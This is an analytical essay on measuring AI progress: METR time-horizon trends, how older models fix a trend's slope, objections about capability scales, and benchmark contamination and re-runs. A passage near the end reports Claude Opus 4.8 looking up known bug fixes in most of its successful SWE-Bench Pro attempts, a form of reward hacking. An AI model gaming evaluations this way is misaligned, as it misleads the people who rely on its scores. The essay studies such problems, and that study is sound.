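ErnestScribbler's check in November 2026 included the uncertainty in human times when estimating the horizons and the trend. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. METR's times leave out people who attempted a task and failed. Accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because those people would have needed longer. Yet the doubling time barely changed, even with a systematic error that more than doubled the horizons.

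METR's formula shows why the trend can stay the same despite such large errors. It depends only on log h − log t, so if every human time t is twice as long as it should be, doubling every horizon h gives exactly the same predictions. The ratio between any two horizons stays the same, and so does the doubling time.

The error cancels only if it is similar for short and long tasks, because weak models' horizons depend more on the short tasks and strong models' horizons depend more on the long ones. It wouldn't cancel if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. Suppose their greater skill cut the measured times by 20% for every tenfold increase in task length. A true tenfold rise in the horizon would then look like an eightfold rise, and the true doubling time would be about 118 days rather than the measured 131.

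Random errors can also affect strong models more. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, and this inflates the horizons of models near the end of the task range. METR estimated the effect by adding extra noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The adjustment made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, but it had a large effect on most estimates for Opus 4.6:

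| Method | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Separate slope for each model | about 12 hours | 7 h 38 min |
| Separate slopes, success capped at 99.5% | about 11 hours | 7 h 4 min |
| One common slope | about 8 hours | 7 h 51 min |
| Weibull curve, from survival statistics | about 11 hours | 6 h 49 min |

The adjusted horizons are much closer together, and the common slope needed the least adjustment. But the extrapolation is very rough. When METR added about as much noise as the data probably already contain, the horizon increased by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

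Correcting for noise lowers this horizon, while counting failed human attempts raises horizons, so making only one correction could make an estimate less accurate. Noise is the greater concern for recent trends because it mostly inflates the newest models' horizons. A trend fitted only to the last few models could be noticeably too steep even if the trend since 2019 is sound.

### Choosing an analysis

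Predicting held-out task families is a good way to choose between analyses because it doesn't favour analyses that find a fast or slow trend. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both of their methods scored better than METR's common slope on all 12 measures they used, although the differences for most individual models were too uncertain to be meaningful. These results are a good reason to prefer their curves for models in the flat range, but the choice matters much less for the strongest models.

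Accurate predictions don't guarantee correct horizons. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, the predictions would be just as accurate, but every horizon would be wrong. The held-out tasks also come from the same suite, so they can't show which curve is right for tasks longer than 30 hours.

Held-out predictions also can't settle what a time horizon should mean. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. On METR's data, this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Both trends can be correct because they measure different things. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so as a model improves, the task length where its success curve crosses theirs can grow much faster than its 50% horizon. If the human curve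 were 70% as steep as the model's, for instance, the crossing point would double about 3.3 times as often.

Re-analyses can also disagree about the same quantity. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Most of METR's alternative methods made the 80% horizons longer instead. METR's result seems more convincing because one of these methods averaged success rates on tasks of similar length. That average includes both hard and easy tasks, so it should have revealed a tenfold error.

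With so many defensible options, an analyst could try twenty and report the one whose trend they like best. Someone worried about AI might prefer a short doubling time, and someone sceptical of rapid progress might prefer a long one. Analysts can also introduce bias unintentionally if they look harder for mistakes in results they dislike. AI has made it easier to try many analyses, and it wrote practically all the code for ErnestScribbler's check.

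Analysts can reduce this risk by deciding how they will choose a method before they see the trend, applying the chosen method to every model, and publishing the results of the methods they rejected. They could also choose the method using only older models and then apply it unchanged to new ones, but the older models may not help with the choices that matter most for the new ones. For example, perfect results on short tasks would have substantially lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, but not that of any earlier model METR tested.

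## How older models fix the slope of a trend

The choice of analysis matters most for the newest models, whose horizons lie near the end of the task range. But the doubling time also depends on the oldest models, and there are usually fewer of them. An error in one old model's horizon can therefore change the estimated doubling time more than an equal error in a recent model's.

### Leverage

A doubling time comes from plotting the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. The usual method, least squares, gives the line this slope:

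slope = Σ (xᵢ − x̄) yᵢ / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is a model's release date in days, x̄ is the average release date, and yᵢ is the base-2 logarithm of the model's horizon. The slope is then in doublings per day, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time in days.

Each model's horizon affects the slope in proportion to (xᵢ − x̄), the time between the model's release date and the average release date. A model released on the average date has no effect on the slope, however wrong its horizon is. Statisticians use the term "leverage" for the influence a point has because of its position.

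Most panels contain more recent models than old ones, so the average date is recent and the oldest models are furthest from it. METR's side-by-side comparison of TH1 and TH1.1, its task suites of March 2025 and January 2026, covers seven models with an average release date in late November 2024. A line through their TH1 horizons has a doubling time of 174 days. The last column shows what happens to that figure if one model's horizon is cut in half:

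| Model | Days from the average date | Doubling time if its horizon were half as long |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | −625 | 153 days |
| GPT-4 1106 | −388 | 160 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +88 | 177 days |
| o3 | +139 | 179 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | +175 | 181 days |
| GPT-5 | +252 | 184 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +361 | 189 days |

Halving GPT-4 0314's horizon shortens the doubling time by 21 days, while halving o3's lengthens it by only 5.

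### From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5

The effect of METR's new suite is easiest to see by comparing only the first and last of these models. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, 986 days later.

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Growth | 54-fold | 91-fold |
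| Number of doublings | 5.74 | 6.51 |
| Doubling time | 172 days | 151 days |

The new suite adds 0.77 doublings over the same 986 days. GPT-4's lower horizon accounts for 0.63 of these, about four fifths, and Claude Opus 4.5's higher one accounts for the rest. The doubling time would have fallen to 155 days if only GPT-4's horizon had changed, and to 167 days if only Claude Opus 4.5's had.

This is an illustration, and METR's own trends use more models. But a least-squares line through all seven models gives a similar result. Its doubling time falls from 174 days to 138, and the two versions of GPT-4 account for about three quarters of the change.

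GPT-4's horizon has the most leverage on the slope, and it is also one of the least certain in the comparison. METR ran GPT-4 on the new tasks using only its old software. If the new software had lowered GPT-4's horizon by 17%, as it seems to have done for GPT-4o on the new tasks, the two-point doubling time would be 145 days instead of 151. GPT-4's horizon also falls in the flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where horizons are unusually sensitive.

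### METR's own doubling times

METR fits its trends to models that were the best available when they came out. In January it published doubling times for three periods, with these confidence intervals for some of them:

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 | Growth per year under TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, partly from TH1 data | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
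| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time fell 21%, from 165 days to 131. Growth is therefore 26% faster, with 2.8 doublings a year instead of 2.2. Both percentages describe the same change, but quoting one as the other understates or overstates it.

The choice of models probably explains little of the difference, although METR had 17 record-setting models for the TH1 trends and only 11 for TH1.1. Growth also comes out 26% faster in the calculation that uses the same seven models for both.

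The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old interval, but that means little because the two suites share so many tasks. The choice of tasks seems to affect the doubling time more than errors in the human times, which barely changed it in ErnestScribbler's check.

The trend since 2024 excludes both older GPT-4 versions, but its doubling time fell by a similar proportion. GPT-4o, from May 2024, may explain this. It is among the oldest models in that period, and METR's four-way comparison of tasks and software put its horizon at 9.2 minutes with the old method and about 5 with the new one. A line from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 113 days with the old figures and about 93 with the new ones, close to METR's 109 and 89. Changing the cut-off date therefore shifts the leverage to a different model without removing it.

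All of these figures predate METR's March correction to its curve fitting. If that correction lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the maximum of 20% and left GPT-4's unchanged, the two-point doubling time for TH1.1 would rise from 151 days to 159.

### Why the joined series hardly moved

METR didn't re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on TH1.1. It joined their TH1 horizons to the new horizons of later models, so the points with the most leverage were identical in both series. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is therefore weak evidence that the long-run trend is insensitive to the task suite.

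The length of the series also keeps the slope stable when individual estimates change. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 289 minutes is 13.1 doublings above GPT-2's two seconds, and raising it to 320 minutes makes the gap 13.2 doublings. GPT-4's lower horizon barely changes the slope because GPT-4 is now near the middle of the chart, but it makes the points fit a straight line less well. METR did find the new fit slightly less linear.

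Using the old figures for the three oldest models means assuming that the new method would not have changed them. If it had halved GPT-2's horizon, the doubling time on the line from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 would be about 7% shorter. The assumption may be roughly right for GPT-2, because its horizon depends mainly on tasks that take people a few seconds, and METR took the new tasks from HCAST, whose tasks are longer. It is harder to guess whether the assumption holds for GPT-3.5. Either way, METR's figure of 196 days can't count as a second measurement of the long-run trend, because the oldest models, which affect the slope most, were never measured again.

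### The update of November 2026

METR released its next suite, TH2, with its capability update of 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days). This is shorter than the earlier estimate of 131 days since 2023 but longer than the 89 days since 2024, so someone could present it as an acceleration or a slowdown. Supporting either claim would require old and new figures that cover the same period and, as far as possible, the same models.

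The update added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

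Such tasks can show a weakness of current models, but a task that every model fails can't help estimate the slope of the trend. Long tasks have a similar problem with older models. With METR's average slope for the success curve, a model with a horizon of 3.5 minutes would complete about 1% of eight-hour tasks and about 0.2% of hundred-hour tasks, so GPT-4 would fail nearly all of them.

To chart a trend from 2023 to 2026, evaluators have to measure the oldest models on short tasks and the newest on long ones. Intermediate models connect the two, and an error in that connection shifts one end of the chart relative to the other. Suppose the length of task that models can complete truly doubles every 110 days, or 6.6 times in two years. If evaluators overestimate the length of the long tasks by a factor of two, the newest models gain an extra doubling, and the doubling time appears to be 96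 days.

Task length might also relate differently to difficulty among the long tasks. Before the update, Nguyen and Fithian warned that there was no reason in principle for the nearly straight relationship they had found above 30 minutes to continue for tasks longer than METR's. If difficulty levels off again among tasks of several days, horizons will rise sharply with little improvement in the models, and if it rises steeply, horizons will seem to stall. A line fitted to the old range of task lengths can't predict either outcome.

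### Other series with older models

Trends on other benchmarks can help show whether METR's trend came only from its choice of tasks. METR estimated horizons in other domains from published scores on nine benchmarks, without rerunning the models. Horizons for software, science questions and mathematics contests were doubling every two to six months. Those for visual computer use grew at a similar rate from a much lower level. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months, though METR had to estimate it with a different method. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain.

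Models answered questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, so a video's length barely predicted how hard the question was. This made the horizon a poor measure for video questions, and METR left the domain out of its main analysis.

Scores for older models were a problem here too. METR had two sources of scores for AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. The horizons it calculated from scores collected online grew faster than those it calculated from Epoch AI's own tests, probably because scores for models of early 2024 were missing. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the earliest model with a score was Claude 3 Haiku. METR thought the larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have done much better. When a trend starts with a model well below the best of its time, the line starts too low and rises too steeply.

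The creator of WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, couldn't afford to time people on the tasks and instead asked four language models to estimate how long a typical AI researcher would need. On these estimates, the horizon grew from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months. The creator's own estimates for three tasks were about a third as long as the language models' for the lowest score on a task and an eighth as long for the highest. Adjusting for this lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months. The trend is similar to METR's since 2023, but the agreement is weak evidence because the human times were estimated, not measured.

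The Epoch Capabilities Index has no unit of time, so its points must be converted before its trend can be compared with a doubling time. The index rose by 24 points from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 19 points a year. Under the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted between capability and METR's time horizons, 24 points correspond to between 4.3 and 5.4 doublings of the horizon, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the anchor. One doubling therefore takes roughly 2.8 to 3.5 months. This is close to METR's recent figures, but it relies on applying a 2025 formula well beyond its data. Some agreement is also expected because the formula was fitted to METR's horizons.

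Most of the series also seem to show that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI examined four measures and found a clear acceleration in three of them (the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks), but not in WeirdML. The acceleration apparently began when reasoning models arrived, and Epoch AI cautioned that it might not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

### Lewis's objection

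Gregory Lewis doubts that such agreement means much. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026), he argues that claims about the speed of progress need an interval scale, on which every one-unit step represents the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. A benchmark score can show that one model is better than another, but a step from 40% to 50% may be a larger or smaller improvement than one from 80% to 90%.

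Horizons are measured in minutes, but equal increases in minutes may not be equal increases in capability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719. The increase between them is larger in minutes than all progress up to Claude Opus 4.5, but it is only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. Counting doublings seems more sensible, but the data are consistent with either measure.

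Lewis suggests that the exponential growth may reflect how long tasks take people more than how AI improves. The time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty, so steady improvement in AI would look exponential when measured in human time. On this view, the straight line of Epoch's index and the steep curve of METR's horizons show nearly the same trend on different vertical axes.

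Epoch's index has the same problem. The S-curve in its formula determines how many capability points separate a score of 50% from one of 90%, and the formula assumes the same curve, shifted or stretched, for every benchmark. Without that assumption, evaluators can recover the order of the models but not the distances between them. Lewis concedes that the exact choice of curve has little effect on the broad picture. He is more worried that people design benchmarks to suit the models of the day, so the benchmarks change along with the models they measure.

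Lewis attributes the acceleration of 2024 to the mix of tasks in METR's suite, which combines very short tasks, each a single action, with much longer ones. A long task resembles a chain of short ones, which magnifies small differences. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a chain of ten steps rises from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement would therefore look like acceleration when models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. Lewis found that METR's scores did start rising faster at about the point where the short tasks run out.

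Something similar may have happened to Epoch's index. Many benchmarks that appeared from 2024 tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the reasoning models released at the time. Their slopes in Epoch's formula are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. If both series switched to tests of reasoning just as reasoning models arrived, they could share a bend that came from the tests. Lewis treats WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, as a rough control because it shows no bend.

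### How strong is the objection?

Lewis says his evidence is far from conclusive. The same steeper slopes would appear if the benchmarks had changed and Epoch's formula had corrected for the change properly. The formula is designed partly to correct for different slopes, so steepness alone can't produce the bend in the index. His explanation of the bend works only if the newer benchmarks also measure a different mixture of abilities. It applies more directly to METR's horizons, because METR's formula has no separate slope for short and long tasks.

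The control is weaker than it first appears. WeirdML's horizons also showed no bend, but the data included only a couple of models from before the supposed change. Detecting a bend requires comparing the slopes before and after it, and so few old models provide hardly any information about the earlier slope.

A doubling time can describe how the length of tasks that models complete with 50% success has changed on a particular suite, without describing capability. Read this way, METR's figures are valid as measurements, but they don't justify the common inference from a constant doubling time to exponential improvement in AI itself.

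Nguyen and Fithian tested whether equal steps on the horizon scale have equal effects on performance. Above 30 minutes, each doubling has about the same effect. But because of the flat range below that, they conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their difficulty scale also relies on an S-curve, so the test can show that the horizon scale is uneven relative to that curve, but not that the curve itself measures capability in equal steps.

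One commenter on Lewis's essay replied that nearly everyone who works on these measures already agrees with him. Another pointed out that temperature scales needed conventions too, and that engineers manage by checking which measurements predict the outcomes they need. That is a good standard, but horizons don't clearly meet it yet. Lewis notes that horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and early 2026, while METR's studies of how AI affected software developers' speed found results ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speedup, with many caveats.

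A fixed panel could test the most specific part of the objection. Evaluators would run the same models, several of them from before 2024, on older kinds of test and newer tests of reasoning, then look for the bend in each group separately. Lewis decided against refitting Epoch's index on older or newer benchmarks alone, because the data were already so sparse that noise might hide the bend. Running every model on every test would remove that difficulty. If the bend appeared only in the reasoning tests, it would still show real progress in reasoning, but it would no longer support a claim about AI in general.

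The objection does little to weaken the calibration itself. Evaluators who run GPT-4 on two suites can see that its horizon changed without knowing how much capability a minute represents. They can also see that METR's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, since both figures use the same unit. The order of the models doesn't depend on whether equal steps in horizon represent equal gains in capability.

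Uneven spacing on a scale matters much more when someone compares rates of progress at different levels of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to that date, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's progress on a capability index. If a point near the top of that index represents half as much improvement as a point lower down, that evidence of a speed-up disappears. METR also had other evidence, but outsiders can't easily check how much its conclusion depends on the index. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

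## What re-running shows about earlier assessments

If an old model does much worse on new tasks than on the original ones, the first assessment may have overrated it, or the new tasks may just be harder. Testing a whole panel helps to tell which. The new tasks are probably harder if all the models do worse, but if only a few do, their earlier scores are suspect.

Even a test that is equally harder for every model won't cost them all the same number of points. On the S-shaped curve in Epoch AI's formula, a single increase in difficulty could have these effects:

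| Score on the old test | Score on the harder test | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 50% | 32% | 18 points |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points |

The second model loses more than three times as many points as the others, but its old score was no less accurate than theirs. Evaluators should therefore compare models that had similar scores on the old test, or fit a curve to the whole panel and look for models far below it.

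### New pictures for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used throughout the 2010s to measure progress in image recognition. They kept testing their programs on the same pictures and often adjusted the programs in response, so many people suspected that scores were rising partly because the programs had been tuned to those pictures.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new pictures by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They again took pictures from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to select those that showed the right object. They then ran more than 60 existing models on the new set.

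Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best program went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, from 56.5% to 44.0%. By one measure, the best program's loss was equal to about five years of progress. But the ranking hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

According to this line, a model with an old score of 80% loses 11.4 points and one with 60% loses 13.6. The new images were probably harder. If familiarity with the old images had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of adjustment, but they lost slightly less than earlier ones.

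Recht and colleagues then varied the difficulty directly. They made three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures, which differed in how often the workers had selected each picture as an example of its object:

| Average share of workers who selected a picture | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

A fairly small change in how the team chose the images eliminated the entire drop. The share for the original images was 71%, close to that of the first set, yet the first set was much harder for the models. The team never found out exactly why.

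A uniform fall in scores doesn't rule out that the original scores were inflated. Years of adjustment could have raised every program's score by about the same amount without changing the ranking, and Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't exclude this. Such inflation would matter little when comparing programs, but it would matter for a claim that one of them had reached human accuracy.

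### New school mathematics problems

The same kind of test on language models gave a less uniform result. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) re-tested models that had results on GSM8K, a school mathematics test from 2021. Their employer, Scale AI, paid people to write new problems of the same kind without help from language models. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed the quality checks, and the team chose 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K to form the new set, GSM1k.

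The team also checked that the new problems were no harder than the old ones from GSM8K. People who had to pick the one new problem out of a group of five succeeded 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes, and 4.4 new ones. The team also ran GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained before GSM8K was public and so could not have seen it. Each model did about equally well on both sets, but GPT-2's result means little because it solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either.

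Some models' scores fell by up to 8 points, while others stayed the same or rose. The pattern is clearest among models that had all scored about 79% on the old problems:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 78.8% | 74.8% | −4.0 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | −3.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 78.5% | 77.6% | −0.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 79.2% | 79.3% | +0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | +3.8 |

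Harder problems should have lowered all five scores by similar amounts. Differences of this size can arise by chance when a team tests dozens of models, but chance makes it much harder to explain why nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families fell. The strongest models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, showed almost no sign of inflated scores.

The family pattern was broadly the same when the prompt changed, but the results for individual models were less reliable. Phi-3-mini's drop shrank from 4.0 points to 0.7, and a DeepSeek mathematics model went from a gain of 3.1 points to a loss of 6.4.

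A selective fall in scores also doesn't show what caused it. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8K, as a rough sign of whether it had seen the problems. Scores tended to fall further for models that were more likely to generate the text, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest falls, showed little sign of having memorised the text. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems, or on feedback that revealed the right steps. In contrast, the Llemma models' training data contained a few GSM8K problems, but their scores hardly fell.

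A model with an inflated score can still be capable. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

### Where the rule can mislead

Contamination that affects all models equally will look like a harder test. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, studied this using stored answers from 47 open models to original and reworded versions of the questions in four benchmarks. The rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

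To check that its method could detect contamination, the study also included models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. One of these models dropped 17 places on the reworded version of GSM8K. The near-perfect correlation among the ordinary models is therefore good evidence that few of them had an unusual advantage, but weaker evidence of how much they had all gained from contamination.

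Rewording can also make questions harder. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, even models that Xiao and Cheng treated as clean scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version. To correct for this, they subtracted a base Llama 2 model's drop in score from every other model's drop. But Llama 2 came out after all four benchmarks, so it may have been contaminated too, and the subtraction would hide any contamination it shared with the other models.

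Older panel models are especially valuable here because they can't have trained on tests that didn't exist yet. They would have helped in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which compares two models' results on 89 coding tasks with their results on altered versions of those tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 13.3 points lower on the altered versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 15.8 points lower. The paper presents these drops as a sign of overfitting, but they are similar in size, so the altered tasks may simply be harder. An equally large drop in a capable model that predates the original tasks would support that explanation.

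The same paper has much stronger evidence about ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, an open model from Baidu. After answering a test question, the model often wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, along with their reference solutions. When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmark entries fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last among four models. Two of the others lost less than 2 points.

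That adjustment is too severe for estimating ability because it treats every leaked problem as one the model could not have solved by itself. It reduces ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%. New problems would give a fairer estimate, but the reproduced text already shows that the original score is unreliable.

A model may score near zero on a harder test because the test is too difficult for it, not because contamination inflated its earlier scores. VentureBeat reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, and zero on the harder DeepSWE. It suggested that some mid-tier models had been overperforming on easier benchmarks that might be contaminated. But the strongest model scored only 70% on DeepSWE, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32%, so the test's difficulty alone could easily explain a weaker model's zero.

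Changes in rank can also be misleading. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied stricter checks to code that agents had already written for SWE-bench Verified, and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions. The top five agents lost an average of 14.6 points, and all of the top 30 changed places. The rejections are good evidence that the old scores were too high, but the rank changes are weaker evidence that particular agents had an unfair advantage, because agents near the top of a leaderboard often score so closely that small differences can reorder them.

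### METR's private tasks

METR's time-horizon suite allows a similar comparison within a single set of tasks. Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 34 are public, so developers could have trained on them, deliberately or not. METR recalculated each model's horizon using only the private tasks.

Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, some up and some down. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. At METR's January estimate of the doubling time, that drop equals about three months of progress. Many recent models' 80% horizons also fell somewhat.

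By the rule, a fall this selective makes the original figure suspect. METR traced nearly all of it to RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks that are all public. Claude Opus 4.5 had already succeeded at one of them every time. These are the two models' success rates on the others:

| RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
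| Solve programming contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Work out a scaling law from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a language model with scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

METR did not conclude that there was contamination. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, and Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at other optimisation tasks. METR suspects the result mainly illustrates how much a few tasks can affect a time horizon.

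This explanation is plausible because removing the public tasks also removes all of RE-Bench, so a model that is good at this kind of research loses some of its best results even if it has never seen the tasks. Opus 4.6 was also near the end of the suite's range, where each long task has a large effect. When METR adjusted for noise in the human times, the gap between the two calculations shrank from 40% to about 30%.

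However, the evidence against contamination is not conclusive. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, and Math-Shepherd's results suggest that a model can gain from related training without memorising a test. A better check would be to give both Opus models a set of new, private research tasks. If Opus 4.6 kept its large lead on these tasks, its RE-Bench results would look genuine.

### When the first score was too low

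Re-running can also show that evaluators underrated a model, often because the test rejected correct work. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which agents carry out through a computer's command line. In one, the marking program required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, but the instructions didn't mention this. Other tasks allowed too little memory or time, or had stopped working because outside software had changed.

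The team repaired the tasks and ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. Scores changed by up to 12 points, mostly upwards, but the two rankings were highly correlated (0.958). Success rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to over 50%, mainly because the old marking had rejected valid solutions.

The repairs didn't help all agents equally. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over 7 points more than expected from the general pattern, while the two weakest agents lost ground. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents failed them with or without the fault. Faults like these can hide progress by the strongest agents, and a re-run with only weak models might not reveal them.

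METR found a more even effect when it looked for faults in its original suite. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, METR left out seven tasks that it considered broken or ambiguous. The model's horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, and GPT-5's rose by the same 28%. The faults had therefore lowered both horizons without affecting the comparison between them. But METR looked for faults only in failed runs, so the higher figures are biased upwards.

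### Release-date tools and present-day tools

Even if the tasks have no flaws, an old model may do better today because people have learned to use it better. Suppose it completed 30% of a set of tasks at release and completes 50% now with a new scaffold. The 30% may still have been an accurate measure of what people could do with the model at the time.

Buchanan and colleagues measured how much the scaffold and time limit affect an unchanged model's score. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, a simpler scaffold. When the team allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Many of the tasks that the models had completed only in Codex were also within their ability in Terminus-2, but they worked too slowly there to finish within the standard limits. An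 assessment that used Terminus-2 with those limits would have underrated what the models could do for a user willing to wait.

Larger token budgets can bring diminishing gains. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, but the benefit was modest beyond 5 million. A developer's own scaffold can also do worse than an evaluator's. METR estimated that the model's horizon would be under an hour with Codex, the developer's scaffold, far below the 2 hours 42 minutes measured with METR's own scaffold, though the two measurements used somewhat different tasks. METR's move to new software in January also lowered the scores of GPT-4o and o3 on the old tasks.

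Some apparent gains come from looking up answers rather than from greater ability. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, published by the coding-tool company Cursor, examined how Claude Opus 4.8 had solved problems in SWE-Bench Pro, which are real bugs that programmers have since fixed. The model had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. Scores fell sharply when the evaluators blocked access to the internet and to the project's later history. Before treating a new scaffold's higher score as evidence that an earlier assessment underestimated a model, evaluators should check that the scaffold doesn't just make the answers easier to find.

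The figure that matters depends on the question:

| Question | Figure needed |
|---|---|
| Did the evaluators do a good job at the time? | The best result possible with release-date tools |
| Is the model safe to keep offering now? | The best result possible with present-day tools |
| Is it safe to release a new model? | An estimate of the best result possible while people can use it |
| How fast is AI improving? | Results with comparable elicitation for every model |

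A safety assessment before release should therefore consider both the model's current score and how much better scaffolds, longer time limits and more skilful users could raise it. The developer of a closed model can test it again later and restrict access if necessary. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so its first assessment needs a larger margin.

A panel can help set that margin. If evaluators re-run models from one and two years ago with today's tools, they can see how much each has gained since release. Suppose five such models gained between 5 and 20 points. A new model would probably gain some points too, so a margin of at least 20 points would be more prudent than none. The new model might still gain more than any of the old ones did.

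### GPT-5 and an invented limit of 180 minutes

A revised measurement can affect a decision that people have already made. Suppose that in August 2025 a company had promised extra safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon above 180 minutes. GPT-5 would have been below this limit at first and above it after METR's January update, although the model was the same. Other calculations put it on either side:

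| Calculation | GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|
| Original suite (TH1) | 138 minutes |
| Original suite without the seven faulty tasks | about 177 minutes |
| Larger suite (TH1.1), January 2026 | 214 minutes |
| Larger suite, if the March correction took off its maximum of 20% | 171 minutes |

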